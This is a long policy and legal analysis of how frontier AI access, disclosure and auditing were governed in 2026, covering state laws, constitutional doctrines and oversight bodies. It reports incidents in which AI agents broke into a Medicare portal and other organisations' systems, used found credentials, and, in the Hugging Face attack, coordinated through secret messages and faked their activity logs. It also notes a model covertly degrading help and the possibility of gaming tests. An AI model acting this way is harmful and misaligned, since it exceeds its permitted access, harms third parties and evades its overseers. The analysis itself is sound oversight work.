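Anthropic and the US government had a lot of power over foreign governments' access in 2026, but little of it was regulatory. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited for access while Anthropic negotiated and Washington imposed restrictions. It had not failed a published test, and its position was more like that of a country waiting for permission to buy another country's fighter jets. The EU could at least use its own legal powers over Anthropic. A small country without such powers would have little to bargain with, though it could turn to Chinese models, as Stimson Center's *We Can’t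 Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned.

### The company as private ruler

Some legal scholars think a company can govern people without being a state, an idea they developed for online platforms. In *The New Governors*, Kate Klonick (2018) studied how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter decided which posts to remove. She found that they trained staff to apply detailed rules and regularly revised those rules under pressure from governments, the media and campaign groups. She concluded that the platforms were systems of governance between the state and people who want to speak. She worried mainly that individual users had no proper appeal and little influence except by leaving, and that powerful people got special rules.

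Frank Pasquale argued more broadly, in LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*, that while a state rules a territory, a company such as Amazon can rule a function, such as online shopping, by setting the terms on which others sell and settling their disputes. In *Between Truth and Power*, Julie Cohen (2019) described sovereignty as the power to decide which information will flow, which she said need not belong to a state. Her description fits an AI developer's filter that blocks a biologist's question about a pathogen.

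Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applied this work to AI developers, whose safeguards affect what people worldwide can ask and learn. Abiri is concerned that no political community authorised the companies to write these rules. Better procedures would not solve this. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews the company's decisions about posts and publishes its reasons. Such a board can justify how a company applies its rules, but not its authority to make them. Lawfare published a similar criticism of the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour, arguing that the document overstates its own legitimacy and obscures who shapes the model.

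Rost rated six ways of governing AI against standards from political theory. The developers' voluntary commitments failed on legitimacy, accountability and "non-domination", which means people can effectively challenge those with power over them. US regulation of medical devices that use AI got the top rating for accountability. These ratings are one person's judgements, and some of the evidence is old. For example, Anthropic's trustees have since gained the power to demand outside reviews. But the gap between the two ratings is wide enough that a few such changes would probably not close it.

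The platform theories do not fully apply to AI, because people can leave a chatbot much more easily than a marketplace. Pasquale's account of Amazon relies on network effects, in which sellers and shoppers attract each other. An accountant gains very little from other accountants' use of Claude, and can switch to Gemini without losing touch with anyone. Cohen has argued that platforms replace markets instead of entering them, but no AI developer has replaced the cybersecurity market.

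Defenders of the theory can answer that leaving a provider is much harder when only one or two companies have a capability. A bank that gets a model five months late cannot make up the lost time. Switching may also become harder as hospitals, banks and public agencies build their work around particular models. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argued in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that market power can then turn into the power to set rules. For now, the theory fits restricted cyber models much better than ordinary chatbots.

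### The company as ordinary vendor

Anthropic took the opposite view in court, where its lawyer argued that a government that dislikes Claude can decline to buy it. The White House similarly insisted in July that companies alone decide when and to whom they release their models. On this view, Anthropic withheld Mythos for the same reason a chemical supplier might refuse to sell a toxic ingredient to a stranger. "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now," the company said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

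But a chemical supplier usually works under laws that govern who may buy what. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that in April no US regulator could have ordered Anthropic to withhold Mythos or to share it. The public was fortunate that Anthropic was careful, since the next company might be less careful.

A supporter of the vendor view can reply that Congress failed to pass the missing law, and that this failure does not make a cautious seller a regulator. That is a good defence of the decision to withhold Mythos, but a weaker one of what developers did afterwards, when they began telling approved firms which staff could use a model, what the firms could do for their clients, and how they had to protect their accounts.

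*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate the two kinds of decision. Wang argues that a developer should limit what its model can do because it knows the model best. But the developer does not know a customer's contracts, local laws or chain of approval, and it may not suffer if a particular action goes wrong. Wang calls this "authority without consequence" and concludes that the organisation using the model should have the final say over its own actions. Wang also promotes a system for recording such decisions, and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the distinction is useful.

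Hegseth could have made the same argument against Anthropic's restrictions, because the department is accountable for its own operations. But the argument is strongest when the organisation that makes the decision also bears most of the harm, as when a bank loses its own money by letting a model approve bad loans. If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong house, the people inside suffer the most, and neither the department nor Anthropic has consulted them.

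### The state as the real holder of power

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the government already has more power than the developers. In *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional, he wrote about the June export controls and told developers that "you do need an explicit green light from the government now", even though the president's order disclaimed any licensing requirement. He argues that a company that builds something as powerful as Mythos affects the sovereignty of the state and cannot expect to stay out of politics.

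Ball described this power without praising it, comparing the government to a drug regulator that appears overnight and bans a medicine after a few patients fall ill. The Food and Drug Administration must give written reasons based in law, and a company can appeal, first within the agency and then to a court. Anthropic had no comparable procedure before it lost the use of two products.

Stopping a model is only part of regulating it, which weakens Ball's position. In June the government had no published standard for Fable 5 and depended on Amazon to find the problem. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that companies still make many of the most important decisions, including what to build, how fast, and with which safeguards. It also cites US controls on advanced chips as proof that Washington can restrict what developers need.

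Ball's supporters could reply that a government can hold a power without using it often. OpenAI's compliance with a mere request about GPT-5.6 is good evidence that the government can override a developer, but it does not show that officials could do the developer's daily work of testing models, vetting thousands of applicants and watching for misuse.

### A joint arrangement

For the newest models, the companies and the government may hold this power together. The Stimson Center warned that restrictions on access were concentrating control in a few companies and US agencies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) finds no single centre of control over frontier AI, because different organisations run the models, the computers, the applications and the places where people use them.

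The companies and the government each have something the other needs. The companies have the models and the people who understand them, while the government has classified intelligence about attackers, large contracts and the legal power to stop exports. In the releases of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, a company proposed or supplied the partners, and officials knew who they were.

The arrangement can be called joint even though one partner was suing the other, because Anthropic and the government kept working together on Mythos throughout their lawsuits. This suggests that neither could easily do without the other. A more serious objection is that joint control can leave nobody responsible, which is a good reason to dislike the arrangement but not to doubt that it exists. When ENISA waited five months, for example, Anthropic could blame US restrictions, and US officials could blame Anthropic's negotiations.

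### When the US Constitution binds a private company

The US Constitution limits what governments may do but mostly does not bind private companies. Under the state action doctrine, courts treat a private body as part of the government only in a few situations. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a shipbuilding company owned a whole town and had a Jehovah's Witness arrested for handing out religious literature in it. The Supreme Court held that the company had to respect freedom of speech because it was running a town.

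Few other companies have met that test. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's public access television channels, and the nonprofit suspended two producers who had made a film criticising it. The Court ruled against the producers. It explained that a private body can count as a state actor if it performs a function that traditionally only governments have performed, if the government compels its action, or if the two act jointly. A government licence, contract, monopoly or heavy regulation is not enough.

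An AI developer would almost certainly not count as a state actor under the first of these tests. Running elections is an exclusively public function, but supplying electricity is not, and selling software is much closer to supplying electricity. The compulsion test matters more for events like the June shutdown, when the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. But a customer in that situation can sue the government directly, as one did.

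A security firm that loses its place on a list of trusted partners would have its best argument in joint action. The firm would have no constitutional claim if Anthropic alone turned it down, but a court might well treat the refusal as the government's act if officials struck the firm off a list that Anthropic had proposed. The firm would first have to find out that officials had removed it, which is difficult when the list is secret, and then show that the refusal violated a right. Nobody has a constitutional right to buy Mythos, but officials may not exclude a firm for criticising the president.

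### When a private company can share public power

The private nondelegation doctrine deals with the opposite problem, in which the government hands its power to a private body. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* describes the doctrine as a restriction on private actors' ability to exercise the power of Congress. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for others in the industry, whose interests often conflicted with their own. Four years later, it upheld a law under which coal producers could only make proposals, which a public agency could accept, reject or change.

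Courts returned to the problem in a long dispute about Amtrak, the US passenger railway. A 2008 law had Amtrak and a federal agency jointly write punctuality standards for Amtrak's trains, which mostly run on tracks owned by freight railways. An appeals court struck the law down in 2013 because it considered Amtrak private. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2015 and held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose. The appeals court then objected that the law let a body with its own commercial interests regulate its competitors. In 2018 it removed the law's arbitration provision and upheld the rest of the standards scheme, because without arbitration the agency could refuse anything Amtrak proposed.

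The agency's control does not have to be very active. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs and revenues, and those estimates determine how much phone companies must pay. The Federal Communications Commission can revise the estimates, but the resulting charge takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the arrangement because the commission appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and has the final say.

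This doctrine would rarely stop a developer from working with the government to choose its partners. A company is already free to pick customers for its own product, so the government has not delegated anything. That changes if an agency gives the company's choices legal force. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Even if Anthropic had drafted the whole list, the department could have removed names, and that would probably satisfy a court. A law that let OpenAI help decide which of Google's models needed a government review would be much harder to defend, because OpenAI would be regulating a competitor.

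The two doctrines give officials opposing incentives. To defend a joint list against a nondelegation claim, they would say that the government made the final decision, but this would help an excluded firm argue that the government itself had turned it away. If they said instead that the company had decided, as the White House did in July, they would weaken the firm's constitutional claim, and any delegated power would be hard to identify because the arrangement is voluntary in form. An arrangement that both sides call voluntary can therefore fall outside both doctrines, even when neither side feels free to leave it.

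### The government as customer and overseer

A government that buys from the companies it oversees has reasons to be too lenient. The military wants the newest models quickly, so a finding that one is unsafe could keep it from soldiers. Just Security observed in April that the US government had refused to regulate the leading developers but still needed them, including one it was openly at odds with.

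The government also has a reason to be too strict with everyone else, because officials lose little by delaying a model's public release if their own agencies can still use it. The NSA reportedly used Mythos while most companies could not, and the agency's director now decides which models are dangerous enough for the government's early review. There is no evidence that he has abused this position, but outsiders cannot check because the test is classified.

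The government can also use safety powers to punish a difficult supplier. The Stimson Center raised this concern because the new controls came soon after the fight over military use of Claude. Ball reported that many people in Washington saw Anthropic's release of Mythos as a move against the government, and he thought the company's support for Democratic candidates had made matters worse. Ball is well connected, but this is one observer's opinion, and Amazon's warning counts against it. Still, officials had no independent body to confirm their judgement of the danger from Fable 5.

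### Whether the companies' rules serve themselves

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI developers are well placed to capture their regulators because officials depend on them for information about AI's dangers. Developers can also gain from the dangers they define, since a company that announces a frightening new capability and sells the best defence against it may win customers who would otherwise have waited. David Sacks suggested in the spring that Anthropic had raised false alarms about safety too often.

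The clearest example of a self-serving rule came with Fable 5. At first, the model secretly gave worse help with certain requests, although Anthropic notified users when its other safeguards applied. Ball described the affected requests as research and engineering on frontier language models, while the Stimson Center described them as distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. Both kinds of work could help a competitor. A researcher at a rival company might have spent days following bad advice without knowing that Anthropic had made it worse. Anthropic apologised after users protested, and made the safeguard visible on 11 June, two days after the release.

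Anthropic had a safety reason for this rule, since a distilled copy might lack the original's safeguards. That could justify refusing the request, but it does not seem to justify deceiving the user. The episode suggests that a company can quietly gain a commercial advantage through a safety measure, perhaps without fully admitting this to itself.

Access policies can help a company compete in less obvious ways. The Next Web described OpenAI's broader programme for vetted security workers as a calculated alternative that the Trump administration might prefer to Anthropic's. In this case, competition probably helped defenders because it gave more of them access. But competition could also lead a company to vet applicants less carefully so it can sign them up before its rivals do.

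Commercial pressure can weaken safety rules too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that companies have very strong reasons to launch quickly, so any required pre-release check could easily be rushed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened promises to hold back when a rival might not. This fits her concern better than it fits the idea that developers exaggerate danger to shut out rivals.

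Other evidence counts against the charge that the companies invented the danger. Mythos found serious flaws that people had missed for decades. Anthropic included Google in the first group of partners to get the model, and OpenAI delayed work on Astra, partly because of its own cyber threshold. These decisions cost money or helped a direct competitor. Emil Michael, Anthropic's main opponent at the Pentagon, also treated the cyber risk as real. According to Ball, he argued that it would soon come from many companies' models, not only from Mythos.

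Anthropic's support for stricter laws is harder to interpret. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing and audits of frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* argued that the export controls might give Anthropic what it had always wanted: a system in which the government must approve new models before the public can use them. Such a system would slow Anthropic too, but unlike a start-up, a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can afford a large compliance department.

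Companies that oppose restrictions have interests as well. By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, had signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models. In a rival letter organised by employees of frontier developers, over 1,300 people asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) argued that this slowdown proposal could make a small circle of companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. That is a risk, although employees who ask the government to slow their own employers are not obviously trying to enrich them.

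There is therefore better evidence for the companies' claims about danger than for their impartiality. Most of the bias is likely to be in smaller decisions, such as which harms to leave off the list, which partners to admit first, and how long everyone else must wait. A company can get these wrong in its own favour while sincerely believing it is being careful. In *Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court objected to some producers making rules for others whose interests conflicted with their own, and it did not require proof of bad faith.

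## What the public can find out

Nobody can catch a company favouring itself in these smaller decisions without seeing how it made them. Outsiders can read a good deal about what developers plan to do, but much less about what developers and governments have done.

| Information | Public | Only the government sees | Only the company sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds and test results | Safety frameworks and summaries of tests | The details of the NSA's classified cyber test | Raw results and internal arguments about them |
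| Access decisions | Criteria, some partners' names, some counts of approvals | Its reasons for accepting or opposing a partner | Refusals, removals and the reasons for them |
| Government contracts | Maximum values, and terms that someone posted, leaked or filed in court | How its staff use a model that the seller cannot monitor | Records from filters that the seller runs |
| Incidents | What companies, victims and outside researchers disclose | What its own investigators find | Activity logs, and incidents it has not reported |
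| Government requests | What companies announce and journalists uncover | The intelligence behind a request | Its reasons for agreeing |

The developers and the government also both withhold some information from the public, including the full text of their contracts and the White House's evaluation framework. OpenAI posted an excerpt it selected from its contract with the Department of War, but readers cannot check whether an unpublished clause changes the meaning of a published one.

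Governments can choose to publish test results, although the early US testing agreements did not provide for this. In August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, Nolan reported. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sending deceptive emails. The institute admitted that it had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters.

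### What California's SB 53 requires

*Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is California's main disclosure law for frontier AI. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A developer would not have to report on an equally capable model trained with less computing power than that.

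The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it sets thresholds, tests models, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The developer must also follow the framework, which was previously voluntary. But the law does not specify how strict the thresholds must be, and the developer can loosen them if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

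When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing and roughly why, but they can't check whether the reason is good.

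The public cannot see companies' assessments of the risks from models they use only internally. Developers send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential. According to a California legislative analysis, late amendments removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements. Other late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

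Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
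- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people, but most known incidents in 2026 still fell well below it. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without company names.

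SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. The company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These provisions do not cover reports to journalists.

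Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. At its May 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic took in that much about every 11 minutes. A public finding that a company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine, but someone would first have to discover the lie. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

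### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's law, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents.

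New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. That wording makes it harder for a company to delay its report by arguing that it had not yet "discovered" an incident, as it could in California.

The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting and publication rules. Large developers fund the office. They must file a statement naming their main owners and renew it every two years, and the office will publish a list of filers. A developer that operates without a statement on file can be fined $1,000 a day. The requirement is closer to business registration than product licensing, because the law doesn't give the office power to turn a developer away because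 its model is dangerous.

The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It keeps incident reports confidential, as California does, and the first annual summary is due in 2028. It has no whistleblower provisions like California's.

### The Medicare breach

The best test of these laws is a series of incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, got into other organisations' computers. In June, an agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching public medical spending in Australia as part of an internal evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

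Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct most of what followed. A Japanese report, Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), adds the meeting of 1 September.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public files |
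| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and does not report the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the email |
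| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Albanese still called the breach unacceptable and complained about the delay and the mailbox. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, reported that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

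OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That could justify some delay, since the company was searching through billions of agent runs and a false alarm would have wasted the government's time. It does not explain why OpenAI reported a break-in by its own agent to the kind of mailbox that security researchers use to report flaws. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles.

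The longest delay was the almost eight weeks before OpenAI noticed anything. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay, but it could have shortened the four weeks that followed. If California's 15-day rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, five days before Altman met Marles. Under New York's rule, it would have had to report by about 15 August.

Neither rule applied. New York's law was not yet in force, and the breach does not seem to meet either state's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophic harm occurred. Even if it had met the definition, OpenAI would have had to report it to California officials, who had no duty to pass the report on to the Australian government. Accounts of the breach do not identify any Australian law that required notice. Hacking is a crime in Australia, and the government set up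 a taskforce to consider whether OpenAI had committed an offence and whether the law was adequate. The government may introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

The Australian government was reluctant to publicise the breach immediately. The messages show officials worrying that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. The public has this record only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for it and the government tabled the documents in parliament on 23 November.

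### US government websites and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents also used several US government websites in ways the company had not intended. One used login details it found online to reach public information from the Census Bureau, and others posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Transluce, an AI security firm, found that another agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website.

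These incidents happened over the summer. OpenAI disclosed the SEC and Census Bureau cases in late September and said it had told the agencies "in recent weeks". It denied that any of them was a breach, and the agencies reported no loss of private data. Altman admitted that the company had disclosed some incidents more slowly than it would have liked because it dealt with the most serious ones first. That order is sensible for an investigation, but it lets the company decide how serious an intrusion into someone else's computer is.

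The July attack on Hugging Face was far more serious. It lasted for days, and OpenAI did not notice until after the intruder had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. About 700 agents took part, leaving secret messages for each other and faking parts of their activity logs.

California did not require a report on this either. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The state's conclusion is not obvious from the text of SB 53, which covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. The law exempts deception during a test only if the test was designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. But the deception must also materially increase the risk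 of a catastrophe, and the state could reasonably have decided that it did not.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and later let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. It limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Their report described the agents' behaviour in detail but could not establish what OpenAI had known and when.

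### Enforcement so far

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When California sued OpenAI, press accounts described claims under older laws and mentioned none under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cyber incidents.

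Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the hack one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53 offers only a fine, so the older laws may be more useful to him even where both apply.

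The complaint also says that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because of its "lack of transparency". It accuses the company of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted letters, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which cites CyberScoop. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major developer has. No court has tested the allegations. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, which supports OpenAI's point about its rivals but also means the public is relying on four companies to report on themselves.

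### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 against what he considered excessive state regulation of AI. The Justice Department then created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An internal memo argued that AI companies should be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation", according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

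In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). A win in that case would leave in place SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating a task force does not by itself displace any state law. Congress passed a statute overriding state laws when the federal government wanted a single set of rules for airlines.

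SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency could therefore weaken the law by putting a secrecy clause in a contract, and the public might never learn of the clause because the contract would be secret too.

### The unpublished White House framework

The Trump administration objects to a patchwork of state rules, but in August it did not plan to publish its own framework for evaluating frontier models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not determine whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside researchers and experts, or something else.

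Smaller developers were unhappy because they did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. Companies working with open-weight models were also unsure whether they could submit a model for review. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. A large company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, but a start-up has to guess what its customers will eventually expect.

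On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework, in a letter released by ARI (2026). They included groups that rarely agree on regulation, such as the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. The organisations accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality. But they argued that it must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation, because officials could use the process to deny or restrict the public's access to a model. They also warned that secrecy could entrench the largest developers, and said that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules.

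The White House has a fair argument for keeping the test secret. If officials published the exact tasks, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign hackers would learn which attacks worry the United States most. But the government could tell developers what "state of the art" means and which officials will review their models without revealing the tasks, so this argument doesn't justify withholding that information.

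### What can reasonably stay secret

Some secrecy protects people outside the company and the government. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described how its agent had made the server run instructions, and publishing that before the agency had repaired the flaw would have helped others copy the attack. The same applies to methods of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Military and intelligence agencies also have good reason to hide which operations use a model, since an enemy who knew could adapt.

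California's legislators similarly justified keeping incident reports confidential by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response. Another argument for confidentiality is that some companies may search less carefully for breaches if every admission leads to headlines and a lawsuit. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and a company that had never looked would have had nothing to disclose. But confidentiality also removes public pressure on officials who are slow or embarrassed, and it does little for other organisations with the same flaw unless someone warns them.

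The case for secrecy is much weaker for access criteria and totals. Anthropic already publishes detailed criteria for its security programme, and OpenAI announced that it had approved 2,000 organisations. Knowing how many others OpenAI had refused seems unlikely to help a hacker. California's planned incident summaries would similarly let officials publish totals while withholding the details. But there are so few frontier developers that an anonymised summary may either reveal the companies or be too vague to be useful.

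Reasons for individual decisions are harder to disclose safely because a precise explanation that helps an honest applicant could also help a criminal prepare a better false identity. A company could, for example, tell both kinds of applicant that it could not confirm their employer, but not say which record made it suspicious.

Governments and sellers can also disclose a contract's limits on how an agency uses a model without disclosing what the agency does with it. OpenAI published its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons for a classified network, and a court published Anthropic's. Neither text named a target or an operation, but readers could compare the two companies' terms and see where OpenAI's were weaker.

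## Auditors and supervisors with the power to stop a company

A company can show an outsider information it cannot safely publish, such as how one of its agents broke into a server. The public then has to rely on the outsider, who may be anyone from a researcher commenting on a finished report to an official who can order a model off the market.

| Kind of check | Example in 2026 | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it sees | What follows if it disagrees |
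|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of reports | METR's review of an Anthropic risk report | The company invites it | The reviewer's own donors, in METR's case | The report and some unpublished material | It publishes its objections |
| Auditor | The external auditors in the White House accord | The company | The company | Safety controls, to an extent the company negotiates | It tells a committee of the company's board |
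| Supervisor that can demand documents | The European Commission | EU law | EU taxpayers | Documents, and the model itself if those are not enough | The Commission can fine the company |
| Supervisor that can halt a release | The European Commission, within the EU | EU law | EU taxpayers | The same | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

The researchers who now work inside Anthropic probably see more of the company than any European official does, but they cannot stop anything it does.

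### Reviewing a company's own report

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on the report and some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though METR did not say that the risk was high.

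Anthropic did not have to change anything in response to METR's review. The review was still useful because few readers could have judged the argument themselves, and METR was free to disagree in public. But a reviewer who works mainly from the company's own account can spot a weak argument more easily than a missing fact.

Outsiders can also test a model directly. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, hacking, laboratory planning and long independent tasks (*Strengthening safety with external testing*). Apollo Research (2026), which does such testing, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and evaluators might soon struggle to verify companies' claims about keeping models under control. Tests of a nearly finished model also reveal little about what it did during training or while employees were using it.

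### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which adds an auditor to each company. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. They agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from getting into other people's systems.
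2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In October he set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that nothing published by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

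The companies got their first deadlines when they met the task force in December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that by 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

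The accord does not specify which records the auditor may open, or whether the auditor may publish its findings or sell the company other services. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still learn very little from its auditor. It could hire a consulting firm on 30 December, limit the firm to checking that certain documents exist, and truthfully announce that it had an independent auditor.

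There are some indirect penalties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive the public, which could include a company that falsely said it was keeping its promises. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force. Shareholders can also sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, so a board may find it hard to dismiss an auditor's report. Both remedies depend on someone learning about the broken promise or the ignored warning.

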